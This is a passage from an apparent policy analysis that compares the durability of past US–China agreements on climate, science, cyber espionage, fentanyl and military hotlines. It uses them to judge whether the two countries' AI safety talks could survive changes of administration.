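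China also has no comparable history of nuclear treaties with the United States. Equal limits have little appeal for Beijing because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China has traditionally said that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first. Xi did not repeat that condition in the remarks China released before the Shenzhen meeting, which may be a small sign of movement. Trump said Chinese officials had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped building.

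China declined to continue its nuclear arms talks with the United States after November 2023, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Moscow walked out of nuclear talks in 1983 but returned within two years, and in the meantime the two sides still had the hotline, the ABM Treaty and the SALT II limits. Beijing and Washington have far fewer agreements to rely on if a dispute interrupts their AI talks. China may also resist limits on AI, as it does on warheads, because freezing both countries at their current levels would preserve an American lead.

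## What does US–China climate cooperation show about changing administrations?

A change of president can end US–China talks even when they are far better established than the AI talks were. Between 2014 and 2023 the two governments issued six main joint texts on climate change, ran two working groups, and helped bring about the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which countries set their own emissions targets. Trump abandoned most of this cooperation in 2017, and in 2025 he abandoned what Biden had rebuilt. China also broke off the talks in 2022, when neither country had changed its leader. China kept its own climate targets through all three breaks, and some contacts continued between experts and between American states and Chinese provinces.

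### Obama and Xi, 2014 to 2016

On 12 November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their countries' climate targets together in Beijing. The United States intended to cut its emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025, according to the text in the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014). China, which had never before agreed to a peak in its carbon dioxide emissions, intended to reach one around 2030 and to get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. Each country had chosen its own target, so the announcement was close to two unilateral commitments, although the presidents put them in one text.

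The White House said the United States could meet its target under existing law. Obama therefore didn't need a hostile Congress to pass anything, but a later president could also stop pursuing the target without Congress. The parties disagreed about the deal immediately. Mitch McConnell, the incoming Republican leader of the Senate, called it an "unrealistic plan", while Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, praised it.

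The cooperation also had staff and projects. A joint working group dealt with vehicles, power grids and carbon capture, and the two governments extended the life of a shared clean energy research centre to 2020. In *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change*, Obama and Xi (2015) called climate a "new pillar" of the relationship. The United States repeated a $3 billion pledge to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries, and China promised ¥20 billion for a fund of its own. The presidents also endorsed a declaration by 24 American and Chinese states, provinces, cities and counties.

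In March 2016, Obama and Xi predicted that their joint efforts on climate change would be "an enduring legacy" of the partnership between their countries (*Joint Statement by President Obama and President Xi Jinping of China*, 2016). Both countries formally joined the Paris Agreement that September at a ceremony in Hangzhou (White House, 2016). Trump won the US presidential election two months later.

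### The first exit

In June 2017 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. He said the country would immediately stop working towards its target and stop paying into the Green Climate Fund. Leaving formally took much longer, because countries could not give notice in the agreement's first three years and then had to wait another year. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, according to *The Trump Administration Steps Back from International Environmental Cooperation* (Knox, Bodansky and Rajamani, 2025).

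The delay kept the United States a member for almost all of Trump's first term, but US climate policy changed anyway. Trump and Xi issued no joint climate statement in those four years, and the Obama-era working group stopped meeting. American officials still attended international climate meetings, which they did not do in Trump's second term.

In September 2020, without an American partner, Xi promised that China would become carbon neutral before 2060, a larger commitment than any he had made alongside Obama. Some American states also stayed in contact with China. Jerry Brown, then governor of California, met Xi in Beijing less than a week after Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. States can share experience with Chinese provinces, but they can't set a national target or replace billions of dollars in federal climate finance.

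### Kerry and Xie return

Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement on his first day in office, 11 weeks after the US withdrawal took effect. He could do this quickly because Obama had joined without a Senate vote, so Biden did not need one to return.

Biden made John Kerry his climate envoy, and in February 2021 Beijing brought back Xie Zhenhua, its former chief negotiator on the Paris Agreement, according to Report.ge's *US and China to work together on climate change*. The two men knew each other well. Kerry had been Obama's secretary of state, and *In brokering US-China climate cooperation*, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, says they had worked together on the 2014 statement.

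John Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, met in Shanghai on 15 and 16 April 2021. The U.S. Department of State's *U.S.-China Joint Statement Addressing the Climate Crisis* (2021) followed on 17 April, less than three months into Biden's term. It listed subjects for further talks, including renewable energy, methane and coal. Kerry wanted to keep climate separate from other disputes. China had dismissed that idea in January but now seemed to accept it, according to The China Project's *U.S. and China commit to ‘taking enhanced climate actions’*.

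The two governments issued a longer text at the UN climate summit in Glasgow that November. In the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021), they planned a new working group that would "meet regularly" and a meeting on methane in the first half of 2022. Both countries intended to publish their 2035 targets in 2025, when Biden's term would be over.

### Beijing stops the talks

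Pelosi, by then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. On 5 August, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed eight responses in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on legal assistance, transnational crime, drugs and the return of illegal immigrants. The last item was the suspension of climate talks.

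China Daily reported that Kerry called the decision to suspend climate talks "disappointing". He had hoped to protect climate cooperation from disputes elsewhere in the relationship, but Beijing had not accepted that separation, or had accepted it only while relations were tolerable. In Xinhua's *US must bear consequences of climate talks suspension* (2022), foreign ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin called the countermeasures justified and described the one-China principle as the "political foundation" of relations.

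This break had nothing to do with a change of administration. Biden and Xi were still in power, Kerry and Xie were still the envoys, and the Glasgow declaration was nine months old. Biden had no authority to forbid Pelosi's trip, so an American president who wants to keep a dialogue going can still lose it because of something Congress does.

China suspended only the bilateral talks. Wang said the country would keep taking part in international climate work, according to CGTN (2022). China also continued with its domestic plans. In Glasgow, it had said it would draw up a national plan to control methane, and it had done so by November 2023.

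### Sunnylands and the working group

Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, and Kerry went to Beijing for talks with Xie in July 2023. The two envoys negotiated for four days that November at Sunnylands, the California estate where Obama and Xi had met in 2013.

The *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023) came out on 14 November 2023, the day before Biden and Xi met at Woodside. It finally started the Glasgow working group. The two countries also agreed to restart an energy efficiency forum and energy policy talks, and each would try to advance at least five large carbon capture projects by 2030. They promised more support for links between states, provinces and cities, and an event for them in early 2024.

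Kerry and Xie chaired the working group's first meeting, held by video in January 2024 (Li, 2024, *Work group with US eyes climate plan*). John Podesta and Liu Zhenmin then replaced them and led a meeting in Washington in May (Tsinghua University, *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action*). They met again in Beijing in September and discussed their countries' 2030 and 2035 targets (Gao and Gao, 2024, *China, U.S. hold meeting on enhancing climate action*). The group could evidently work without the two friends who had founded it, at least while both presidents wanted it to. No later meeting appears on the public record.

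### Did old texts and old colleagues speed things up in 2021?

One explanation for the quick start in 2021 is that Kerry and Xie already knew each other and had earlier agreements to build on. Biden's envoy had a joint statement within three months, while Obama was almost six years into his presidency when he and Xi announced their targets in 2014. The Shanghai statement was also much easier to write than the 2014 announcement because it contained no new emissions target.

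The earlier statements also seem to have mattered less than one might expect:

| Joint text | Earlier US–China climate text it recalls | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, November 2014 | A 2013 understanding on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of strong greenhouse gases | National targets for 2025 and 2030 |
| Washington, September 2015 | The 2014 announcement | Finance pledges and a shared position for the Paris conference |
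| Washington, March 2016 | The 2014 and 2015 texts | A date for signing the Paris Agreement |
| Shanghai, April 2021 | None | Subjects for new talks |
| Glasgow, November 2021 | The Shanghai statement | Plans for a working group and on methane |
| Sunnylands, November 2023 | The Shanghai and Glasgow texts | Start of the working group; 2035 targets to cover all greenhouse gases |

The presidents and envoys reaffirmed earlier texts from the same presidency, but the Shanghai statement named none of the three that Obama and Xi had made. It relied on the Paris Agreement, whose temperature goal and unfinished rules gave the envoys plenty to discuss. So the earlier text that probably helped was an agreement among nearly 200 countries, not a bilateral statement.

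Biden's envoy didn't cite the climate statements, even though Biden had been Obama's vice-president and had no obvious wish to disown them. Trump's failure to mention the AI understandings from Woodside or Lima may therefore be weaker evidence that he rejects them than it seems.

The case that the two envoys, Kerry and Xie, made a difference is stronger. They trusted each other, and they reached agreement even though the political foundations for cooperation were, according to the podcast *Positive Breakthroughs*, much weaker under Biden than under Obama. However, Beijing brought Xie back after Biden had picked Kerry, and it could have appointed somebody else if it had wanted to stall. His return was therefore partly a sign that China already wanted to talk. Biden was also hosting a climate summit on 22 April, which gave both envoys a deadline.

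The 2022 suspension is a rough test of how much experienced negotiators and existing texts help. Kerry and Xie were still in place and had two recent joint texts, but their next one came 15 months after the suspension. The working group first met 26 months after the Glasgow declaration. Experienced negotiators and existing texts probably sped up agreement on wording once both governments wanted to cooperate, but they don't seem to have had much influence on whether the governments wanted to.

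### The second exit

Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after the United States gave notice. He also went much further than in his first term. The State Department closed the climate envoy's office and its climate negotiations office, according to Knox and colleagues. The administration also cancelled $4 billion that earlier administrations had pledged to the Green Climate Fund. By February 2025, American officials seemed to have skipped several international meetings. *US officials absent from international climate meetings* (Centre for Climate Reporting, 2025) described this as a shift from Trump's first term.

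The United States is also due to leave the UN climate convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The Senate approved the convention, the 1992 treaty underlying the Paris Agreement, and the United States stayed in it through the next five presidencies, including Trump's first. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a later president would have to rejoin the convention first. Lawyers disagree about whether that would take a new Senate vote, so a one-day return like Biden's may not be possible again.

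The closed offices complicate the Asia Society's argument, made about the Geneva AI talks, that a channel needs institutions with expertise and authority to outlast an administration. The climate talks had a dedicated office, a working group that met regularly, and subjects on which officials had made real progress, but none of these protected the talks from a president who rejected their purpose. Having institutions may even have given the new administration something to close. Institutions could still protect a channel from neglect.

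China kept at least one of its Sunnylands promises after the United States withdrew. In September 2025 Xi announced that China would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. The target covers the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, as Kerry and Xie had agreed it would. Many analysts thought it too weak for the Paris temperature goal, which both countries had also agreed at Sunnylands to respect. It will take longer to judge China's Glasgow promise to reduce coal consumption between 2026 and 2030.

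In June 2026 China's environment minister said the international process would not "stop, or even slow down" because some countries were absent, according to AsiaOne's *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (2026). This was too optimistic, as the next UN summit, in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November, two days late and without a comprehensive agreement. CCTV, China's state broadcaster, quotes Li Gao, the head of the Chinese delegation, as calling this a setback but promising to carry out China's five-year plan and national climate target. The American absence may have made agreement harder, but countries were also arguing about fossil fuels, as they had at earlier summits.

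For the second year running, the US federal government sent nobody to the UN climate summit. Governors, members of Congress and former officials went to COP31 anyway and promised that the United States would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). Kerry suggested that this could happen if a Democrat won in 2028 (Gelles and Friedman, 2026, *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*). Expert contacts with China also continue. In October 2026, Stephen Orlins, head of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, discussed climate and AI with a Tsinghua University dean in Shanghai (Peng and Zhang, 2026, *Beyond political cycles*).

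Knox and colleagues argue that American positions "flipping with every change of administration" undermine confidence in the country as a negotiating partner. Other governments are adjusting. *With US out of picture, EU tries to fill the climate void* (Mathiesen and Weise, 2025) reports that the European Union is trying to make the kind of climate deals with Beijing that only Washington used to get.

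### Where AI resembles climate

The climate statements were non-binding, like the AI understandings, but much more substantial, because they were joint texts with numbers and dates. The 2014 announcement still did not keep the next president interested, so the closely matching AI texts of September 2026 are unlikely to do so by themselves.

AI may also be taking the place that climate once had in the relationship. Climate was on the agenda when Xi visited Washington in 2015, and AI was expected to be high on it when he returned in September 2026, according to *AI, trade, Taiwan and climate* (2026). A central place in the relationship gives both presidents a reason to produce something on the subject at each summit. It also makes the subject a target, because Beijing can punish Washington by suspending talks that Washington values. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit*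 (2026) notes that the September summit left Taiwan unresolved. Another crisis over Taiwan could therefore interrupt the AI dialogue. It might also interrupt the incident channel when the two governments most needed to avoid a misunderstanding.

AI and climate change are less alike in how partisan they are. Trump has called global warming the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world" and warnings about AI safety a "hoax". Yet he agreed to talks on AI after a new model alarmed his officials. His administration has had no comparable change of mind about climate change. Many Republicans have made opposition to climate agreements part of their party's identity, but neither party has done this with AI talks with China. Keeping the AI dialogue may therefore be easier for the next president than keeping the climate talks would have been for Trump.

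### Where the comparison fails

China had strong reasons of its own to keep its climate targets. It sells solar panels and electric cars, and cleaner energy improves the air in its cities. The two countries' interests in AI safety are less settled, and a company or an army that is cautious could lose its lead. Of the AI understandings, the Lima promise is most like the climate case, because each government has its own reasons to keep it.

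The Paris Agreement also gave the two countries a place to meet when their bilateral talks had stopped, and Biden could rejoin it. The United States and China have no equivalent agreement on AI.

States and cities also can't replace federal cooperation on AI as easily as they can on climate. California can cut its own emissions and compare methods with a Chinese province. It can regulate AI companies too, but it doesn't control American intelligence or nuclear forces, and Beijing would not treat a governor's warning about a rogue AI system as a message from the US government. Scientists and companies may be better substitutes, although export controls limit what they can share.

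Climate targets run for ten or fifteen years, so a country that stops working toward them for one presidential term can still do some of the work later, at a higher cost. But AI models change within months. If the AI talks lapse for another four years, officials who return to them may find that the systems they discussed are obsolete and the tests they agreed to share no longer measure the main dangers.

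## Which other US–China arrangements lasted through several presidents?

The 1979 science agreement, the 2008 military telephone link and China's 2019 fentanyl controls have all outlasted the presidents who made them. The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking lasted about three years. Arrangements that last may still get little use, since China can leave the telephone unanswered and the science agreement now covers very little joint work.

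| Arrangement | Form | On paper in late 2026 | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology Agreement, 1979 | Executive agreement, renewed about every five years | Runs until August 2029 | Little work between the two governments |
| Defence telephone link, 2008 | Executive agreement | Still in place | Routine calls; China refused one in the 2023 balloon crisis |
| Cyber pledge, 2015 | Non-binding | Neither government seems to have renounced it | Washington has accused Beijing of breaking it since 2018 |
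| Fentanyl controls, 2019 | Chinese regulation | In force, with later additions | Rules apply continuously; police cooperation stops and starts |

### The science agreement

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the Science and Technology Agreement on 31 January 1979. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) calls it the first major agreement between the two governments. Carter wanted closer ties with China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Later presidents used it for other purposes, such as drawing China into the global system and working together on health, energy and climate.

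The US–China science and technology agreement sets terms for joint projects but doesn't require agencies to run any. Agencies have added about 30 protocols and 40 sub-agreements to it, on subjects from farming to nuclear fusion. A president who renewed it therefore committed to very little, and refusing to renew it would have disrupted several departments at once. Scientists could also point to results. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* credits the cooperation with a study that helped prevent millions of birth defects and with flu monitoring that improved the seasonal vaccine. Trump's first administration renewed the agreement in June 2018, as the trade war was starting, after adding protections for intellectual property.

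Routine renewal broke down in 2023. American critics said China had used joint research to catch up. In 2017, US patent officials had identified more than 400 Chinese patents from projects under the agreement that China had commercialised with no commercial benefit to the United States. Biden's officials used six-month extensions to gain time, let the agreement lapse on 27 August 2024, and signed a new version on 13 December, five weeks before Trump returned to office. Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024) dates the new term from the day the old one lapsed.

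The new version is much narrower. It covers only work between the governments, whereas the old one also encouraged cooperation between universities. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that it is limited to basic research and excludes the development of critical and emerging technologies. The US government's list of those technologies includes AI, so the oldest framework for scientific work between the two countries is of little use for joint work on AI models. The US also obtained a clause against arbitrarily detaining visiting scientists and an annex on sharing data.

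John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on China, complained that the late signing limited the next administration's choices. But Trump could still have given notice of withdrawal. VOA's *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation* lists Marco Rubio, then a senator, among the opponents of renewal. A month later Rubio became secretary of state, and his department oversees the agreement. The department published the new text in April 2025, and there is no public sign that the United States has tried to leave. In May 2026 CGTN's *Shifting tech landscape* described the agreement as narrower but continuing.

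It is much harder to find work that the two governments are doing under the agreement. CSIS described their scientific cooperation in 2025 as "highly constrained" and did not expect a quick recovery. Export controls had spread to more fields, Washington was cutting research budgets, and the National Institutes of Health had barred its grant recipients from sharing the money with foreign partners. None of this required changing or ending the agreement. Peng (2026), in *Science in the crosshairs*, warned that political friction might be undoing decades of joint research.

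An almost empty agreement still has some value, because the last renewal took 16 months to negotiate and a new agreement would probably take longer. But routine renewal protected it only while renewal was uncontroversial. The current term ends in August 2029, seven months after the next president takes office, and a president who dislikes the agreement can let it expire.

### The cyber pledge

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial gain. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armed forces. Like the AI understandings, it was non-binding, but outsiders could partly check whether China kept it, because security companies count break-ins.

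The best-known figures are in *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye. The company searched its records back to early 2013 and found 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them at American organisations, by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that FireEye's monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) quotes security executives and government advisers as saying that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

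But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made the pledge, so the pledge can't have started it. FireEye offers three other causes. Xi was centralising the armed forces' hacking units and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private business. Researchers had exposed Chinese operations in detail, beginning with FireEye's own 2013 report on an army unit. And the US government had begun to punish the hackers, charging five Chinese officers in May 2014 and preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit.

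The charges fit the timing best, since the decline began within weeks of them. Xi's main reorganisation of the military's cyber forces came only at the end of 2015, although his anti-corruption campaign was under way by 2013. But nobody can separate these causes with much confidence from a single turning point. FireEye also saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment.

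FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so its count would also have fallen if hackers had become better at hiding. It described the remaining threat as "less voluminous but more focused". But a company that sells protection against hackers has little reason to play down the danger, which makes its report of a decline more believable.

It was also hard to say which break-ins violated the pledge. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups got into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group gathered files on navigation software, which could help either a weapons programme or a commercial rival. The promise not to "knowingly support" theft also leaves plenty of room for hacking through contractors. In The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cyber Spies Target Asian Neighbors*, a security specialist says hackers often work this way, which makes the government's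 role very difficult to find.

Trump's officials repeated the pledge in October 2017 at a US–China dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity in Washington, where both governments said they would keep carrying out what Obama and Xi had agreed. This reaffirmation was much clearer than any that either AI understanding has received, and it came under a president who had campaigned against Obama's record on China.

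The agreement broke down within about a year of its reaffirmation. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said publicly that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors said that part of the campaign, which targeted companies that manage other firms' computer systems, ran from about 2014 to 2018. If they were right, some of the theft continued through the pledge, the measured fall in hacking and the reaffirmation. In 2021 the Biden administration accused the same ministry of using contract hackers and charged four more people over a campaign that had run until 2018. Beijing denied the accusations.

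The pledge had no law, budget or renewal date behind it. It depended on China's interest in avoiding sanctions and a public quarrel. By late 2018 the United States had imposed tariffs on about half of what it bought from China, so Beijing probably had less to lose by breaking the pledge. The change of president may therefore have weakened the pledge through the trade war, even though Trump's officials had endorsed it.

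### Fentanyl

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. Until 2019, Chinese chemists could avoid a ban on one version by slightly changing the molecule. In Buenos Aires on 1 December 2018, Xi promised Trump that China would control the drug. From 1 May 2019, China controlled all fentanyl-type substances as a class, including versions nobody had made yet.

China kept its promise, and American officials reported that direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China then fell sharply. But the supply continued because Mexican gangs made the drug themselves, largely from Chinese chemicals that the class rule did not cover.

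The rule survived both the change from Trump to Biden and Beijing's decision in August 2022 to suspend cooperation on drugs along with the climate talks. The suspension stopped work that needed both governments, such as sharing intelligence on particular sellers and shipments. American investigators lost their regular partners, though Chinese police could still enforce Chinese law.

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to resume the work, and a joint working group met in Beijing two months later. In September 2024 China put controls on three more chemicals used to make fentanyl, which a UN commission had voted to control in March 2022. Slow administration may explain some of the delay, but Beijing also seems to have been in no hurry to help Washington while relations were bad.

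In early 2025, Trump put a 10% tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl, then raised it to 20%. China retaliated, but in July 2025 it placed controls on two more fentanyl ingredients and the whole class of nitazenes, another group of synthetic opioids. After Trump halved the tariff at Busan in October, China began requiring special licences to export 13 drug-making chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico.

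The rules have accumulated under three American presidencies, counting Trump's two terms separately, while police cooperation has stopped and restarted. Their legal form only partly explains why the rules have lasted. Chinese ministries made the 2019 rule by administrative notice and could withdraw it the same way, but that would legalise new versions of a deadly drug in China, which Beijing has no reason to want. The export licences of November 2025 are more vulnerable, because they apply only to North America and followed a tariff cut that a later president could reverse.

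### The telephone that China need not answer

Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed in 1997 to set up a hotline between presidents. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which had to land on the Chinese island of Hainan. According to *Another "Hotline" with China Isn't the Answer* (Morris and Marcrum, 2022), the two governments did not use the hotline, and China answered no American calls for 24 hours.

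The defence ministries got their own line in 2008. Arms Control Today's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries* reports that the agreement followed years of talks and a personal request from George W. Bush to President Hu Jintao. Defence Secretary Robert Gates made the first call that April and congratulated his Chinese counterpart on a promotion, according to *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008). Morris and Marcrum found that officials used the link regularly, but only for routine business. They apparently did not use it in 2016, when the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea.

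On 4 February 2023 an American warplane shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington said was spying and Beijing said had blown off course. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China refused (*China refused call with Pentagon chief on day of balloon downing*, 2023). Five days later a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said the United States had "failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue" by shooting down the balloon (The Washington Times, 2023).

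The refusal may have complied with the two ministries' procedure for crisis calls, which allows either side to decline a request. The procedure, published by the USC US-China Institute, is voluntary. The side that wants to talk normally gives 48 hours' notice, but in a crisis it can ask for a call at once. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, "positively or negatively", and may offer a different officer.

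Morris and Marcrum give two reasons why the answer is often no. Senior Chinese officers may not speak to foreign armed forces in a crisis until Communist Party leaders have approved what they will say. Beijing also suspects that Washington wants hotlines to make operating near China's coast less risky, and would rather the Americans stayed away. Morris and Marcrum conclude that another hotline would only raise false hopes. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes a more mixed attitude, in which Beijing also values hotlines for safety, signalling its intentions and its reputation as a responsible power.

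According to War on the Rocks, China generally suspends military contacts during a crisis and negotiates new ones afterwards. Talks on the presidential hotline, for example, followed the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996. *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* (Kuramitsu, 2024) likewise reports that, after the balloon crisis, the two presidents agreed at Woodside to restore military contacts, and defence officials met at the Pentagon in January 2024. Of these breaks, only the one in 2001, ten weeks into George W. Bush's presidency, may have coincided with a new American president's change of policy.

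Scheduled meetings have a better record than emergency calls. Under a 1998 agreement, the two militaries meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Beijing cancelled these talks in 2022, but they later resumed. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports a session in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. Officers reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and discussed topics for 2027. Attending such a meeting doesn't require a quick political decision, and low-level officers can do most of the work.

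A newer working group on crisis communications has met less regularly. It first met in October 2020, under Trump. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) calls the group annual, but Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) counts the meeting of 2–3 November 2026 as only the fourth.

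Both governments now want more than the existing telephone link. In November 2025, when the link was already 17 years old, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said he and the Chinese defence minister had agreed to "set up military-to-military channels", according to The Watch. Xinhua reported in September 2026 that the two sides would sign their planned memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". By mid-November disagreements within the Trump administration were slowing it down, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Russian magazine Profil, and there was no public sign of a signature by early December. If the memorandum still lets either side decline a call, it will not fix what went wrong in February 2023. The AI incident channel will have the same weakness unless the two governments agree that someone must answer.

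## How does China use past agreements to hold new presidents to them?

Chinese officials quote what earlier American presidents agreed to and tell the new president that the United States is still committed to it. They have done this for decades, with some success, using the three joint communiqués that deal with Taiwan. They have also tried it with several general formulas for the relationship, most of which faded when a new president took office. They have hardly tried it with AI. Of eight official Chinese statements and documents from May 2025 to May 2026 that could naturally have mentioned the AI understandings, one cites Lima, and none appears to cite Woodside or Geneva.

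### How a phrase becomes a commitment

The "constructive relationship of strategic stability" that Xi and Trump adopted in May 2026 shows how the method works. The Communist Party governs partly through fixed phrases, known as *tifa*, which its leaders draft carefully and its officials repeat word for word. *Beijing Wrote the Script*, a commentary from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, describes the new phrase as a *tifa* and concludes that Chinese officials worked on it for months before the summit.

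The American side then has to accept the phrase, or at least not challenge it. In this case the White House included it in its own fact sheet, adding that the relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity". The German Marshall Fund suspects that Trump's staff thought the phrase was diplomatic boilerplate to go with a trade package.

After the meeting, Beijing records the phrase as a consensus between the leaders and explains what it means. Foreign Minister Wang Yi did this on the last day of Trump's visit. In *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings*, Wang (2026) called the phrase the most important political understanding that the presidents had reached. He also attached obligations to the phrase Trump had accepted, saying that both countries must keep competition within "proper limits", respect each other's "core interests" and abide by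 the three communiqués. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, points out that the White House fact sheet does not mention Taiwan.

Translation can make an agreement look firmer in one language than in the other. The Chinese title of the same briefing, given in a bilingual version of Xinhua's *Wang Yi Briefs Media on China-US Heads-of-State Meeting and Its Consensus*, uses *gongshi*, usually translated as "consensus". The ministry's English title uses the looser "common understandings".

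Officials and state media then repeat the phrase, and they especially welcome hearing it from Americans. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference* says that Chinese state media reported approvingly on Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of it at a security conference. In November Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, used a longer version at the New York dinner where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also spoke. According to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), Xie described the agreed relationship as one of "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and said China wanted to carry out the leaders' consensus. He kept the two American conditions and put a Chinese one in front of them, so Washington can at least change the wording of a formula.

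China's last step is to put the phrase to a new president. It has not yet done so with this phrase, but Wang said the phrase would guide relations "over the next three years and beyond". Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the three years alone extend into the next presidency.

### Taiwan: three communiqués and two replies

The three communiqués are the oldest texts Beijing uses in this way, and none is a treaty. In the first, in 1972, Richard Nixon's government acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait held that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it. The second established diplomatic relations from January 1979. In it, Jimmy Carter's government recognised the People's Republic as China's only legal government and again "acknowledged" Beijing's position on Taiwan. In the third, in August 1982, Ronald Reagan's government said it intended to reduce arms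 sales to Taiwan gradually.

The Chinese version of the 1979 text uses a word closer to "recognise" than to "acknowledge". Washington regards the English version as the binding one. Chinese officials therefore speak of a one-China *principle* that the United States has accepted, while American officials speak of their own one-China *policy*, which takes no position on sovereignty over Taiwan.

Xinhua reports that Xi told Biden in Lima, at the meeting that produced the sentence on nuclear weapons, that both sides must observe the one-China principle and the communiqués, which he called the political foundation of the relationship. Eighteen months later, Wang asked Trump's government to abide by the same texts and "honor its international obligation".

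The United States has replied with documents of its own. In the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, Congress made it American policy to provide the arms Taiwan needs to defend itself. In July 1982, a month before the third communiqué, Reagan's government gave Taiwan what became known as the Six Assurances. Among other things, it said it had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales to Taiwan or to consult Beijing about them. Reagan also recorded privately that any reduction in arms sales would depend on Beijing's commitment to a peaceful solution.

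American officials usually cite the Taiwan Relations Act and the Six Assurances together with the three US–China communiqués when they describe their policy. The act and the assurances point in a different direction from the communiqués, so a new president inherits both sets of commitments and can emphasise either. The act has the most legal force in the US because a president can't repeal it.

In December 2016, before his first term began, Trump took a telephone call from Taiwan's president and said he did not see why the one-China policy should bind the United States unless China made a deal on trade and other matters. He and Xi did not speak for several weeks. When they did, on 9 February 2017, the White House announced that Trump had agreed, "at the request of President Xi", to honour "our 'one China' policy". This is the clearest case of a new president backing down over an inherited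 commitment that Beijing wanted kept. But Beijing was willing to withhold normal relations over Taiwan, and it would be unlikely to do that over AI talks.

### Formulas that belong to one president

Beijing's general descriptions of the relationship have had much shorter lives than the communiqués.

| Formula | US president | Did Washington use it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Constructive strategic partnership", 1997 | Clinton | Yes | George W. Bush campaigned on calling China a strategic competitor |
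| "New model" of great-power relations, 2012–13 | Obama | Briefly, and without adopting Beijing's definition | Trump's first secretary of state repeated the definition in 2017 |
| "San Francisco vision", 2023 | Biden | Not in the White House readout | Xi and Trump adopted a different formula |
| "Constructive relationship of strategic stability", 2026 | Trump | Yes | Still in use |

ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China (But Drop ‘Constructive Strategic Stability’)* includes an account from someone who interpreted for a Chinese delegation soon after the summit. The delegation came to the United States to find out what the 1997 phrase "constructive strategic partnership" might mean, but did not get an answer during its week in Washington, New York and Disney World.

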